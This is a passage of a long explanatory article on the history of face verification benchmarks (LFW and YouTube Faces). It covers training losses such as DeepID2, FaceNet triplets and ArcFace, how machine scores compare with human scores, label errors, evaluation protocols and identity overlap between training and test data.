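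Lu and Tang argued that this approach suits faces because its complexity adapts to the data, whereas a deep network's designer must choose the number and size of the layers in advance. They also shaped the kernel so that matched pairs resemble each other more than they resemble mismatched pairs.

Their other main idea was to train the model on several kinds of photographs at once. They drew 40,000 pairs from each of four collections: laboratory pictures with controlled poses and lighting, pictures of people aged 16 to 77, and two sets from the web. When the model extracted features for another classifier, it scored 89.33% after training only on LFW and 97.79% after training on the four collections as well. When the Gaussian process was itself the classifier, the score rose from 86.25% to 93.73%. Using the first method to produce features and the second to classify them gave the final 98.52%.

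For 160,000 training pairs, the full $K$ would have 25.6 billion entries. Lu and Tang used approximations to avoid computing all of them, but still reported long training times and heavy memory use.

### DeepID2 and the distance between two photographs

A network trained to name people can give two photographs of one person very different embeddings and still name both correctly, which is a weakness if the aim is verification. *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2014) dealt with this by adding a second loss, computed on pairs of photographs. Its system, DeepID2, used the same celebrity photographs as DeepID.

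The identification loss is the softmax loss already described. For two embeddings $f_i$ and $f_j$, the verification loss is

$$V = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f_i - f_j \rVert^2 & \text{if they show the same person} \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\; m - \lVert f_i - f_j \rVert)^2 & \text{if they show different people} \end{cases}$$

Here $\lVert f_i - f_j \rVert$ is the distance between the embeddings and $m$ is a margin. With a margin of 1 and a distance of 0.6, the loss is 0.18 if the photographs show the same person and 0.08 if they show two people. Training pulls the embeddings together in the first case and pushes them apart in the second. Photographs of two people add nothing to the loss if their embeddings are already more than 1 apart.

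The total loss for a pair of training photographs is the identification loss of each photograph plus $\lambda V$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second task. Training on both tasks worked better than training on either alone. When $\lambda$ was zero, the embeddings of one person's photographs were too spread out. When $\lambda$ was very large, the embeddings of different people began to overlap, because nothing forced the network to learn many ways in which people differ. A value of 0.05 worked well.

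Sun and colleagues then tested the two halves of the verification loss separately, using a single network and comparing embeddings by plain distance. The network scored 86.43% on LFW without the verification loss and 94.95% with it. Accuracy was 94.43% when the loss only pulled photographs of the same person together, and 86.23%, no better than without the loss, when it only pushed different people apart. Training the network to identify thousands of people already separated them well, so the verification loss helped mainly by bringing together photographs in which the same person looked different.

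The rest of the gain came from using more patches. One patch gave 95.43% with the Joint Bayesian comparison, four gave 97.75% and 25 gave 98.97%. Sun and colleagues then selected patches six more times, each time from those left over, and combined all seven groups to get 99.15%.

DeepID2+ relied less on combining networks. Sun, Wang and Tang (2014) described it in *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*. They made each network larger, increased the training set to about 290,000 photographs of 12,000 people, and applied both losses at several depths of the network instead of only near the end. The best single network scored 98.70%, compared with 96.72% for DeepID2's best, and 25 networks together scored 99.47%.

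### FaceNet and triplets

Google's FaceNet dropped the naming task. Schroff and colleagues trained it on triplets, each made up of an anchor photograph $a$, a positive $p$ (the same person) and a negative $n$ (someone else). The anchor should be closer to the positive than to the negative by at least a margin $\alpha$, which they set to 0.2 in squared distance:

$$L = \max\left(0,\; \lVert f(a) - f(p) \rVert^2 - \lVert f(a) - f(n) \rVert^2 + \alpha\right)$$

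Suppose again that each embedding has two numbers. Let the anchor be (0.6, 0.8), the positive (0.8, 0.6) and the negative (0.8, −0.6). The squared distance from the anchor is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 to the positive and 0.04 + 1.96 = 2.00 to the negative. The expression is then 0.08 − 2.00 + 0.2 = −1.72. Because this is negative, the loss is zero and the network learns nothing from this triplet.

A negative at (0.28, 0.96) is more useful. Its squared distance from the anchor is about 0.13, so the loss is 0.08 − 0.13 + 0.2 = 0.15. The negative is further from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin. Training will move the three embeddings until the gap between the two squared distances is at least 0.2.

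Most triplets are like the first one, so Schroff and colleagues had to look for informative triplets during training, within batches of about 1,800 faces that included about 40 photographs of each chosen person. Always picking the most similar face of another person as the negative could make the network collapse early in training, giving every face the same embedding. They found it safer to pick negatives like the second one, which are slightly further from the anchor than the positive.

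FaceNet was usually trained on 100 to 200 million face images of about 8 million people, which took 1,000 to 2,000 hours. It scored 99.63% with a single network and no 3D model. Positioning the face still helped, since accuracy fell to 98.87%, or about 68 errors instead of 22, with a fixed crop from the centre of each LFW image. DeepFace's accuracy fell much more without alignment. A network trained on enough faces at different angles evidently doesn't need them turned to the front first.

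FaceNet may not have needed so many photographs. Schroff and colleagues trained a smaller model on different amounts of data. At a false match rate of 0.1%, its true match rate was 76.3% with 2.6 million images, 85.1% with 26 million and 86.2% with 260 million. In *Deep Face Recognition*, Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2015) reached 98.95% on LFW with one network and 2.6 million images, slightly above FaceNet's score with the fixed crop.

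### ArcFace and the angular margin

In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) went back to training a network to name people. They point out that the number of possible triplets grows very rapidly with the size of the training set, which makes useful ones hard to find. ArcFace instead compares each photograph with one learned centre per person and builds a margin into the softmax loss.

Both the embedding, which has 512 numbers, and the centres have length 1, so the similarity between them is the cosine of the angle between them. Let $\theta_y$ be the angle between a photograph and the centre of the correct person, and $\theta_j$ the angle to the centre of person $j$. The loss for one photograph is

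$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

Deng and colleagues set the scale $s$ to 64 and the margin $m$ to 0.5 radians, or about 28.6 degrees. During training, the loss treats every photograph as 28.6 degrees further from the correct centre than it is.

In a training set of two people, a photograph's embedding might lie 40 degrees from the correct person's centre and 70 degrees from the other's. Without the margin, the scaled similarities are 64 × cos 40° = 49.0 and 64 × cos 70° = 21.9. Softmax gives the correct person a probability of almost exactly 1, so the loss is practically zero and training leaves the embedding where it is. The margin increases the first angle to 68.6 degrees, which lowers its scaled similarity to 23.3. The probability drops to 0.80 and the loss rises to 0.22, so training continues to move the embedding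 towards the correct centre. At test time, the system compares the two photographs' embeddings without a margin.

Deng and colleagues compared several losses using the same network and the same half a million training photographs. On LFW, plain softmax scored 99.08% (about 55 errors), a triplet loss 98.98% (about 61) and ArcFace 99.53% (about 28). With a larger network and 5.8 million photographs of about 85,000 people, ArcFace scored 99.83% in one of their tables and 99.82% in another, a difference of one pair. Deng and colleagues also used LFW during training to compare settings, although its creators had meant the scored pairs for one final test.

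### The scores side by side

The table includes only training images from outside LFW, and the error counts are approximate.

| Date | System | Training images | Networks | LFW accuracy | Pairs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By April 2014 | DeepFace | 4.4 million, plus 3 million for one network | 8 | 97.35% | 159 |
| April 2014 | GaussianFace | 160,000 pairs | none | 98.52% | 89 |
| June 2014 | DeepID | 202,599 | 100 | 97.45% | 153 |
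| June 2014 | DeepID2 | 202,599 | up to 200 | 99.15% | 51 |
| December 2014 | DeepID2+ | 290,000 | 25 | 99.47% | 32 |
| March 2015 | FaceNet | 100 to 200 million | 1 | 99.63% | 22 |
| 2018 | ArcFace | 5.8 million | 1 | 99.83% | 10 |

Facebook's page for *DeepFace* (2014) has the date June 24, but Lu and Tang were already citing its score in April.

Some of the other entries depend on how one counts. For DeepFace, Taigman and colleagues describe eight networks, but Learned-Miller and colleagues list four and Parkhi and colleagues list three. For DeepID2, Learned-Miller and colleagues list 25 networks, which fits the score of 98.97%, but the final 99.15% drew on seven groups of patches from a pool of 200 networks. Learned-Miller and colleagues also give 200,000 training pairs for GaussianFace, while Lu and Tang's description adds up to 160,000. For FaceNet, Learned-Miller and colleagues give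 260 million images.

DeepID2 made a third as many errors as DeepFace with a small fraction of the training photographs, so the size of the training set does not explain the ranking. The number of networks is a better guide. In 2014 the best scores came from combining dozens of networks, much as the human score came from combining ten workers' judgments. From 2015, a single network could reach scores that high.

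### What the researchers claimed

The DeepFace paper's title includes the phrase "Closing the Gap to Human-Level Performance", and Taigman and colleagues describe the system's accuracy as "closely approaching human-level performance". That description is fair, since DeepFace scored 97.35% and humans scored 97.53%, a figure labelled "Human, cropped" in their results table. For DeepID, Sun and colleagues wrote that 97.45% was "on par with the human-level performance of 97.53%".

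Lu and Tang made the strongest claim, writing that GaussianFace "for the first time beats the human-level performance (97.53%, cropped)". Their paper's title does not mention the cropping. People who saw the original images had scored 99.20%, and GaussianFace made nearly twice as many errors as they did.

Lu and Tang discussed this near the end of their paper. They noted that people normally use more than the cropped face, and concluded that passing the human score "may only be symbolically significant". They also argued that the test put people at a disadvantage because the faces were unfamiliar, which is doubtful, since LFW includes many celebrities.

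With DeepID2, Sun and colleagues moved the comparison to the higher human figure, calling the system's 99.15% "on par with the 99.20% accuracy of human" viewers who saw the whole image. The difference was three pairs. They emphasised that their system had seen only the face, while the people had also seen the background, so in that respect its task was harder. By November 2014 other groups were making the comparison too. *Learning Face Representation from Scratch* (2014), which introduced the CASIA-WebFace training set, describes 99% on LFW as "on a par with human performance".

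DeepID2+ passed the higher human score of 99.20% a month later, with 32 errors to the workers' 48. But Sun and colleagues wrote in their introduction only that deep networks "begin to approach human" performance on tests such as LFW. Schroff and colleagues claimed a "new record accuracy" for FaceNet and did not compare it with people. Tencent reached 99.65% in the same year by combining networks for 20 patches, according to Learned-Miller and colleagues. The best-known claim of beating people rests on the lower of the two human scores.

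Deng and colleagues list two other human scores for LFW alongside ArcFace's 99.82%: 97.27% for "individual" and 99.85% for "fusion", which presumably means several people's answers combined. They do not explain how the scores were measured. If the figures are right, one person gets about 164 pairs wrong and a group gets 9 wrong, so combining answers removes nearly all the errors. ArcFace would be far more accurate than one person and nearly level with the group, with about two more errors.

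### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The LFW scores of dedicated face models have hardly changed since ArcFace. *FunFace* (2026), which introduces a new training loss, reports scores between 99.80% and 99.85% for current models. In *DenseFace* (2026), a large network trained on the WebFace12M collection scores 99.78%, and a new way of comparing its embeddings gives 99.78% or 99.83%, depending on the version. *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* (2026) lists methods published in 2025 at 99.66% to 99.80% and its own models at 99.82%.

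The highest of these scores, 99.85%, corresponds to 9 errors. ArcFace made 10 in 2018. All of these models score well above both human scores from 2009, and they differ from one another by only a few pairs.

These scores don't apply to general multimodal models, the chatbots and assistants that accept images as well as text. A dedicated face model learns from millions of labelled faces to map photographs of the same person to nearby points. A general model must handle every kind of image, and one that describes photographs well may still fail to tell two similar strangers apart.

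## How did people and machines compare on YouTube Faces?

People outperformed machines for longer on video than on photographs. In September 2014, five months after GaussianFace outscored Mechanical Turk workers on LFW's cropped photographs, a study found that such workers still beat software on YouTube Faces. Machine accuracy on YouTube Faces has since risen from about 91% to about 98%, but wrong labels in the test make the last few percentage points hard to interpret.

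### Building a test from YouTube

Wolf, Hassner and Maoz (2011), in *Face Recognition in Unconstrained Videos with Matched Background Similarity*, modelled YTF on LFW. They searched YouTube for all 5,749 names in LFW and downloaded the top six results for each, which gave them 18,899 videos of 3,345 people. They then ran the Viola-Jones face detector on every frame, at 24 frames per second. They kept only clips that showed a face for at least 48 consecutive frames (two seconds) and in which the centre of the face moved less than 10 pixels between frames. Finally, they checked the names by hand and removed identical videos and slide shows of still photographs.

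YouTube Faces has 3,425 clips of 1,595 people. The average clip has 181 frames and lasts about seven and a half seconds, while the longest runs over four minutes. Nobody has more than six clips, so no one person dominates the collection as George W. Bush does in LFW. But 591 people have only one clip, so they can't supply a matched pair.

The test has 5,000 pairs of clips in ten folds. Each fold has 250 matched and 250 mismatched pairs, and no person appears in more than one fold. Scoring works as it does for LFW. The test includes 2,500 of the 3,024 different matched pairs that the clips can form.

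Video gives a system many views of a face, but each view is usually worse than a news photograph. Wolf and colleagues mention poor lighting, difficult poses, motion blur and compression damage, and note that amateurs made many of the videos. Taigman and colleagues blame motion blur and distance from the camera for most of the drop in quality. They also say that professionals took most of the celebrity images in both LFW and YTF, so it is unclear how much of YTF is amateur footage. The selection rules removed some of the hardest material, because the Viola-Jones detector favours frontal faces and the 10-pixel limit excludes faces that move quickly.

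### Matched background similarity

Two clips can look alike because of lighting or pose, whoever is in them. Clips of two strangers in dim light, both looking left, may look more alike than clips of one person in two different rooms. Wolf and colleagues designed a method, matched background similarity, to discount such resemblances.

To compare clips A and B, the method starts with a pool of frames from the training folds, which show other people. It finds the pool frame most similar to each frame of A, then the second most similar to each, and so on until it has collected 250 frames. These show strangers in lighting, poses and image quality similar to those in A. The method then trains a classifier to separate A's frames from the strangers' frames. Since lighting and pose are similar in both groups, the classifier has to rely mainly on differences between the faces.

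The classifier then scores each frame of B by how strongly it resembles A rather than the strangers. The method averages these scores, repeats the procedure with A and B swapped, and averages the two results.

This method scored 76.4% ± 1.8% using a description of each frame's fine texture, or about 1,180 errors in 5,000 pairs. With the same description, comparing the two most similar frames of each pair of clips scored 65.7%, and comparing only the most frontal frame of each clip scored 62.5%. Using the whole pool instead of the matched frames also lowered accuracy, which supports the reasoning behind the method. However, the method did not entirely remove the influence of the setting, since the matched pairs it accepted with the highest confidence scores came from the same scene.

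### Turning many frames into one answer

A system built for photographs can also handle video by comparing frames. Best-Rowden, Klare and colleagues (2013), in *Video-to-Video Face Matching*, set out the simplest rules for combining the results. If clip $U$ has $a$ frames and clip $V$ has $b$ frames, the mean rule averages the similarities of all the frame pairs:

$$s(U,V) = \frac{1}{ab}\sum_{i=1}^{a}\sum_{j=1}^{b} s(u_i, v_j)$$

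Suppose a system accepts pairs that score above 0.5. Four frame comparisons for a matched pair might give similarities of 0.71, 0.32, 0.66 and 0.59, where the 0.32 comes from a blurred frame. The mean is 0.57, so the system correctly accepts the pair, although it would have rejected it on the blurred frame alone. For a mismatched pair, the similarities might be 0.12, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.09. The mean is 0.24, so the system correctly rejects the pair. The max rule, which keeps only the highest similarity, would give 0.55 and accept the pair because of one misleading frame.

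Averaging helps because random errors partly cancel. Suppose a matched pair's similarity would be 0.6 without any noise, and each frame comparison strays from that value with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.2$. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the variance of the average of $n$ comparisons is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With independent errors, $\rho$ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Frames from one clip share the same lighting, camera and haircut, however, so their errors are not independent. The table shows how often the average would fall below 0.5 and the system would miss the match, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve:

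| Comparisons averaged | Missed, independent errors | Missed, correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 4 | 16% | 22% |
| 16 | 2% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 16% |

Most of the benefit in the right-hand column comes from the first few comparisons. The benefit of pooling people's answers levels off in a similar way when they make the same mistakes.

DeepFace averaged its comparisons of 100 randomly chosen frame pairs. To adapt the comparison to video, Taigman and colleagues took 50 frame pairs from each pair of training clips and gave each the label of its clip pair. The CASIA-WebFace network, described in *Learning Face Representation from Scratch*, used 15 frames from each clip and averaged all 225 comparisons. For FaceNet, Schroff and colleagues averaged every comparison between the first 100 detected faces in each clip, up to 10,000 comparisons. Using the first 1,000 faces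 instead raised accuracy from 95.12% to 95.18%, a difference of three clip pairs. The average clip has 181 frames, so many clips had few frames to add, but the result fits the pattern in the table.

So many comparisons need not take long. If similarity is the sum of products of two embeddings, the average over all frame pairs equals the similarity of the two average embeddings:

$$\frac{1}{ab}\sum_{i=1}^{a}\sum_{j=1}^{b} u_i \cdot v_j = \bar{u} \cdot \bar{v}$$

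A system can therefore average the embeddings within each clip and compare the two averages. But a plain average gives a blurred frame as much weight as a sharp one. Best-Rowden, Klare and colleagues argued that good frames should count for more, and they tested choosing frames by how frontal the face was and by the face detector's confidence score.

### Machine scores from 2011 to 2025

| Year | System | YTF accuracy | Pairs wrong, out of 5,000 |
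|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Matched background similarity | 76.4% | 1,180 |
| 2013 | Best method on the official list | 79.7% | 1,015 |
| 2014 | DeepFace, one network | 91.4% | 430 |
| 2014 | CASIA-WebFace network | 92.24% | 388 |
| 2014 | DeepID2+ | 93.2% | 340 |
| 2015 | FaceNet | 95.12% | 244 |
| 2015 | VGG-Face | 97.3% | 135 |
| 2017 | Attention-set method | 97.58% | 121 |
| 2018 | ArcFace | 98.02% | 99 |
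| 2025 | DCSCR | 94.42% | 279 |

The official results page, kept by Tel Aviv University, lists four methods from 2013 with accuracies between 78.9% and 79.7%. Despite these scores, the methods would have worked poorly where false matches must be rare. According to Best-Rowden, Klare and colleagues, the method with 79.1% accuracy recognised only 38.4% of matched pairs at a false match rate of 1%, and 23.34% at 0.1%.

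The same paper suggests that the academic scores understated what software could do before DeepFace. Best-Rowden, Klare and colleagues tested three unnamed commercial programs, and each did better than the published methods despite being designed for still photographs. Combining all three improved on the best published result by 20%. The researchers compared true match rates at fixed false match rates, so there is no accuracy figure to include in the table. The programs may also have benefited from training on outside data.

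DeepFace then made fewer than half as many errors as the best method on the official list had. FaceNet made 244 errors, compared with 340 for DeepID2+, whose score Schroff and colleagues report.

Adapting a network to video brought large gains. The CASIA-WebFace network scored 88.00% when it compared frames directly. Transforming its embeddings to suit the YTF training clips, without using the labels, raised the score to 90.60%, and learning the comparison from the labels raised it to 92.24%. Parkhi and colleagues' VGG-Face network gained even more. *von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model-based Deep learning* (2017) gives its accuracy as 91.6% before tuning on YTF and 97.3% afterwards. *Attention-Set based Metric Learning for Video Face Recognition* (2017) also gives 97.3% after tuning, but 92.80% before.

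The 2017 attention-set paper reports 97.58% for its method, which used up to 50 faces from each clip. This is the highest accuracy across the thresholds tried, so it slightly overstates the method's performance. ArcFace's 98.02% comes from a public leaderboard, HyperAI's *Face Verification On Youtube Faces Db*, where only SeqFace scores higher, at 98.12%.

Recent results on YTF do not continue the upward trend. *DCSCR* (2025) reports 94.42%, less than VGG-Face reached ten years earlier. But DCSCR is a general method for classifying sets of images, and its score is the best only among the methods chosen for comparison, so it does not show what the strongest face networks can do.

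YTF is still harder for machines than LFW. ArcFace made 10 errors on LFW's 6,000 pairs of photographs but 99 on YTF's 5,000 pairs of clips. *OODFace* (2024), which tested face networks on clean and artificially damaged images, also found lower accuracy on clean YTF clips than on LFW and attributed the difference to YTF's more complex and varied scenes. ArcFace had the highest accuracy on clean clips, but changes to people's appearance hurt it particularly badly. Another network, TransFace, handled added motion blur better, so a high score on YTF does not guarantee that a system will do equally well on worse video.

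### About a hundred wrong labels

Some of the remaining errors come from mistakes in the test's labels. Mistakes reported to YTF's creators after its release affected about 100 of the 5,000 pairs. When Taigman and colleagues used the corrected labels, DeepFace's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 92.5%.

That rise amounts to 55 pairs, fewer than the number of wrong labels, because correcting a label raises a system's score only if the system had disagreed with the wrong label, and lowers it if the system had agreed. If exactly 100 labels changed and DeepFace's answers stayed the same, it must have disagreed with about 78 of the wrong labels and agreed with about 22, for a net gain of 56. DeepFace was evidently right about most of the mislabeled pairs.

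The labeling errors also limit how high a score can meaningfully go. With 100 wrong labels, a system that answered every pair correctly would score only 98.0%. ArcFace's 98.02% would be nearly perfect if it was measured on the original labels, but would mean about 99 real mistakes if it was measured on the corrected ones. VGG-Face and ArcFace differ by only 36 pairs, so different versions of the labels could explain the whole gap.

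It is often unclear whether researchers used the original or the corrected labels. Tel Aviv University's *YouTube Faces* page has both a list of the errors and a corrected set of pairs. The university promised recommendations for reporting results "later on", but the page has none. The official results page still lists DeepFace at 91.4%. Schroff and colleagues compared FaceNet with that figure rather than the corrected 92.5%, and the developers of the CASIA-WebFace network did the same. Neither group specified which labels it had used for its own score. If FaceNet was scored on the corrected labels, its advantage over DeepFace is 2.6 points instead of 3.7.

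### People on YouTube Faces

Best-Rowden and colleagues published the first human results for YTF in September 2014. They had Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India compare unconstrained faces in still images and videos. On YTF, the workers did better than the machines, especially when the videos showed some of the surroundings as well as the face.

Context also helped people in the 2009 experiment, where they did surprisingly well on LFW with every face blacked out. A video may offer even more clues, such as a television studio or a familiar stage, and results from matched background similarity had already shown that some matched pairs come from a single scene. So when people could see the surroundings, part of their lead over the machines came from recognising the occasion. But the workers also beat the machines when they couldn't see the surroundings, so context does not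 explain the whole result.

Familiarity may explain more of it, and is also the likely reason the American workers did better than the Indian ones. YTF takes its names from LFW, so it has the same weakness as a test of how well people match strangers' faces. A worker who recognises an actor in both clips can match them despite blur that would stop someone who had never seen the actor.

Combining the workers' judgments with those of a commercial face matcher gave better results than the workers' judgments alone. A less accurate matcher can still help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a pair shows the same person, but the lighting differs and most workers hesitate, so their average score is −0.2 on a scale where anything above zero means "same person". If the software gives the pair +1.0, the combined average is +0.4, which counts as correct. Blanton, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *A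 Comparison of Human and Automated Face Verification Accuracy*, interpreted the improvement as a sign that people and software use complementary information.

### When machines caught up

Nobody seems to have announced that a machine had passed people on YTF, as Lu and Tang did for LFW. The result showing people ahead dates from September 2014, six months before FaceNet and a year before VGG-Face. *MegaFace* introduced a test with a million faces in May 2015, after FaceNet's release. It still described human vision as seemingly better than software, especially at very low false match rates. Blanton and colleagues wrote in 2016 that recent results on LFW and YTF had narrowed the gap between people and machines.

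The label errors allow a rough comparison of people and machines in 2018. On the original labels, even a person who judged every pair correctly would score about 98%. If ArcFace's 98.02% was measured on those labels, people could not have had a meaningful lead over it. On the corrected labels, a group of attentive viewers who knew the celebrities might score higher than ArcFace. Machines had probably overtaken the average viewer by then, since one person working alone scores well below a pooled group, but the 2014 study is not enough to tell whether they had also overtaken groups.

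The YTF comparison attracted less attention than the LFW one partly because it appeared months after DeepFace, whose makers had a human score to aim for on LFW but not on YTF. It also gave the makers of new systems less to advertise, since people still did better than machines.

By then researchers were looking for harder material. *Pushing the Frontiers* (2015), which introduced a new collection of photographs and videos with more extreme poses, reported that scores on LFW and YTF had begun to level off. The newest entry on YTF's official results page is from 2016. Researchers still use YTF, and *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) lists it among its benchmark datasets, but its human results are now rarely mentioned. *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases* (2023) cites the 99.20% human score on LFW and says its authors knew of no measurement of human accuracy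 on any other large benchmark.

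## Did the training rules make the scores comparable?

The LFW rules fix the test pairs, but in the category that includes all the leading systems, they don't limit how many named faces a system may train on. The systems that approached or passed the human score trained on from about 200,000 to more than 100 million photographs, so their scores show which system did best on LFW but not which method was better. The rules forbid training on the people in the test, but a later audit found nearly half of those people in one widely used training set.

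### The two original rules

In 2007, Huang and colleagues allowed two ways of using LFW's own training pairs. Suppose the training folds match George W. Bush's 10th image with his 12th, and his 42nd with his 50th. The unrestricted rule lets researchers use the names, so they can tell that all four images show Bush and make four more matched pairs: 10 and 42, 10 and 50, 12 and 42, and 12 and 50. Under the image-restricted rule, they must discard the names and keep only the labels "matched" and "mismatched", so they have no simple way of knowing that images 10 and 42 show the same man.

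Researchers may still link pairs that share an image. If images 1 and 2 match, and images 2 and 3 match, they can infer without using names that images 1 and 3 match.

The unrestricted rule allows far more training pairs. An image-restricted system gets 5,400 labelled pairs in each round, while Bush's 530 images alone can form 530 × 529 / 2 = 140,185 matched pairs. Huang and colleagues asked everyone to state which rule they had followed, because they did not want to forbid the extra pairs or penalise researchers who preferred not to handle thousands of them.

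Names seem to help a good deal. Learned-Miller and colleagues describe a 2009 system that learned to measure the distance between two faces. It scored 79.27% without the names and 87.50% with them, although the higher score also came from combining three methods instead of using one.

### Outside data and the six protocols

Both rules assumed that researchers would train only on LFW, but many soon brought in other material. Some used it only to prepare the images, for example with a program that had learned from other photographs to find the corners of the eyes. Others trained the recognition system itself on large collections of named faces. The curators at first split the image-restricted results into those with and without outside data, and then decided that using it only for alignment was a different matter again. By 2014 there were so many variations that Huang and Learned-Miller replaced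 the scheme with six protocols:

| Protocol | Matched/mismatched labels in LFW | Names in LFW | Outside images, marked facial features | Outside names or pair labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | no | no | yes | no |
| Image-restricted, no outside data | yes | no | no | no |
| Unrestricted, no outside data | yes | yes | no | no |
| Image-restricted, label-free outside data | yes | no | yes | no |
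| Unrestricted, label-free outside data | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Unrestricted, labeled outside data | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Outside data counts as label-free if nobody can use it to tell that two images show the same person. A million anonymous faces would qualify, but an unlabelled video of one face would not, because following the face from frame to frame produces matched pairs. No protocol combines the image-restricted rule with labelled outside data, because withholding LFW's names makes no useful difference to a system that can learn from any number of other named faces.

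The scores of one 2013 system suggest how much identity labels in outside data can help. Learned-Miller and colleagues report that it scored 93.18% with label-free outside data and 95.17%, or about 120 fewer errors, after training on 99,773 photographs of 2,995 named people. DeepFace, GaussianFace, the DeepID systems and FaceNet are in the same category as the second result, but their training sets differ greatly in size.

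The curators rely on researchers to declare what they used. If a paper leaves the protocol unclear, the curators may ask its authors, omit the result from the official page or list it under the most permissive protocol.

### DeepFace's "unsupervised" score

Taigman and colleagues label DeepFace's LFW scores "unsupervised" (95.92%), "restricted" (97.00% and 97.15%) and "unrestricted" (97.35%). These labels describe only how they used LFW. They didn't train on LFW for the 95.92% score, but they had already trained the network on 4.4 million Facebook photographs of named people.

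Huang and Learned-Miller define "unsupervised" much more strictly. A method may not use anyone's name, whether from LFW or elsewhere, because names are enough to make matched and mismatched pairs. Under that definition, every version of DeepFace falls under "unrestricted with labeled outside data", where the curators list its 97.35%. The definitions appeared the same year as DeepFace, so Taigman and colleagues may not have seen them in time. The DeepFace paper's table also labels four earlier systems "restricted", but the curators place all four in the same category as DeepFace.

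*Learning Face Representation from Scratch* likewise calls the CASIA-WebFace network's score of 96.13% "unsupervised", although the network had trained on images of 10,575 named people. It explains in a footnote to another score that the term means no supervised training on LFW.

Huang and Learned-Miller also hold that an unsupervised method can't have an accuracy, because accuracy depends on the threshold. In the earlier invented example of ten pairs, a threshold of 0.88 gives 60% accuracy and a threshold of 0.50 gives 80%. Without labels, a researcher has no basis for choosing between them.

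Huang and Learned-Miller forbid unsupervised methods from using the proportion of matched pairs to choose a threshold. Half of LFW's pairs are matched, so accepting exactly half of them works well in the invented example, giving 80%, but it relies on knowing how many pairs have each label. They ask instead for the AUC, which requires no threshold and is 0.88 in the example. Some researchers had argued that a method should still count as unsupervised if only its threshold came from labelled pairs. Huang and Learned-Miller agreed that this might be of scientific interest, but not that it was unsupervised learning. Taigman and colleagues report the 95.92% without explaining how they chose the threshold.

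### What the stricter protocols are for

Systems that use labelled outside data do much better, but Learned-Miller and colleagues argue that the others are still worth studying because the stricter protocols measure how well a method learns from a fixed, small amount of data. That matters for recognition problems where nobody has millions of labelled examples.

They also make a theoretical argument. The nearest-neighbour method finds the stored examples most similar to a new case and copies the most common answer among them. Statisticians have known since the 1970s that this crude method becomes as accurate as any method can be as the number of examples grows without limit. The interesting question is therefore how quickly each method approaches that accuracy, and researchers can compare methods in this way only if all of them learn from the same examples.

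DeepFace made fewer errors than the best of the four earlier systems in its table, but its training set had about 44 times as many named photographs as that system's main outside training set. The two LFW scores therefore don't show how much of the gain came from 3D alignment and a deep network, and how much came from Facebook's photographs. *Learning Face Representation from Scratch* argues that such entries are "solutions" made up of an algorithm and a dataset, and can hardly be called methods. The paper released CASIA-WebFace so that other groups could train on the same faces.

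None of this makes large outside datasets illegitimate. Learned-Miller and colleagues say that it is also interesting to push accuracy as high as possible with no limit on the data, and that collecting large datasets and learning from them are practical problems in their own right. For comparison with people, the most permissive protocol may even be the fairest, because the workers in the 2009 experiment had been looking at faces all their lives. (They also knew many of the celebrities, which no protocol allows software to do.)

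### Test people in the training data

All six protocols prohibit training on the people in a test fold. A system that trains only on LFW can meet this rule by training on the other folds, because no person appears in more than one fold. Developers usually train a large network just once, before the ten rounds, so they have to remove from their outside data everyone who appears in any fold.

Identity overlap, the presence of the same person in the training data and the test, makes the test easier. Suppose a network has trained on 200 photographs of one actor, some with a beard and some taken decades apart. Training has pulled the embeddings of these photographs together and pushed them away from everyone else's, so two new photographs of the actor will probably have similar embeddings too. The network may then match them correctly even if it would have failed with two equally different photographs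 of a stranger. LFW is meant to test how well a network matches photographs of strangers.

Taigman and colleagues checked for overlap by comparing the names in their training set with those in LFW and YouTube Faces. The developers of CASIA-WebFace also compared names, using edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one name into another. They removed 1,043 people and described the rest as an independent training set for LFW.

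Names are an unreliable guide to identity, however. "John Smith" and "Joan Smith" are one change apart but are different people, while "Bill Clinton" and "William Clinton" are four changes apart and are the same man. A distance limit loose enough to catch Clinton would also remove many unrelated people. A name check can also miss someone listed under a stage name, a former surname or a different spelling of a foreign name, and it can't find a photograph filed under the wrong person. Taigman and colleagues put the rate of labelling errors in their Facebook photographs at about 3%, which would mean roughly 130,000 wrong names, though presumably few of those photographs show LFW's celebrities.

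In *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* (2018), Wang, Liu and colleagues rechecked CASIA-WebFace and found 17 people from LFW still in it. The overlap with one part of MegaFace was much worse, at 42 of its 80 people. When they removed the overlapping people and retrained their network, its accuracy in searching MegaFace's gallery fell from 75.23% to 72.47%. They did not report the same comparison for LFW.

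Larger training sets needed more cleaning. MS-Celeb-1M, a web collection, originally covered about 100,000 people. *Loss Function Search for Face Recognition* (2020) used a public name-matching script to remove 14,718 people from a cleaned version because they also appeared in several test sets, including LFW. *Mis-classified Vector Guided Softmax Loss for Face Recognition* (2019) removed 14,186 from the same collection, but could not check one of its test sets for overlap because the names in it were not public.

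### How much overlap raises the score

*Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct measurement for LFW. It examines MS1MV2, another cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. ArcFace was trained on its 5.8 million photographs before scoring 99.83%.

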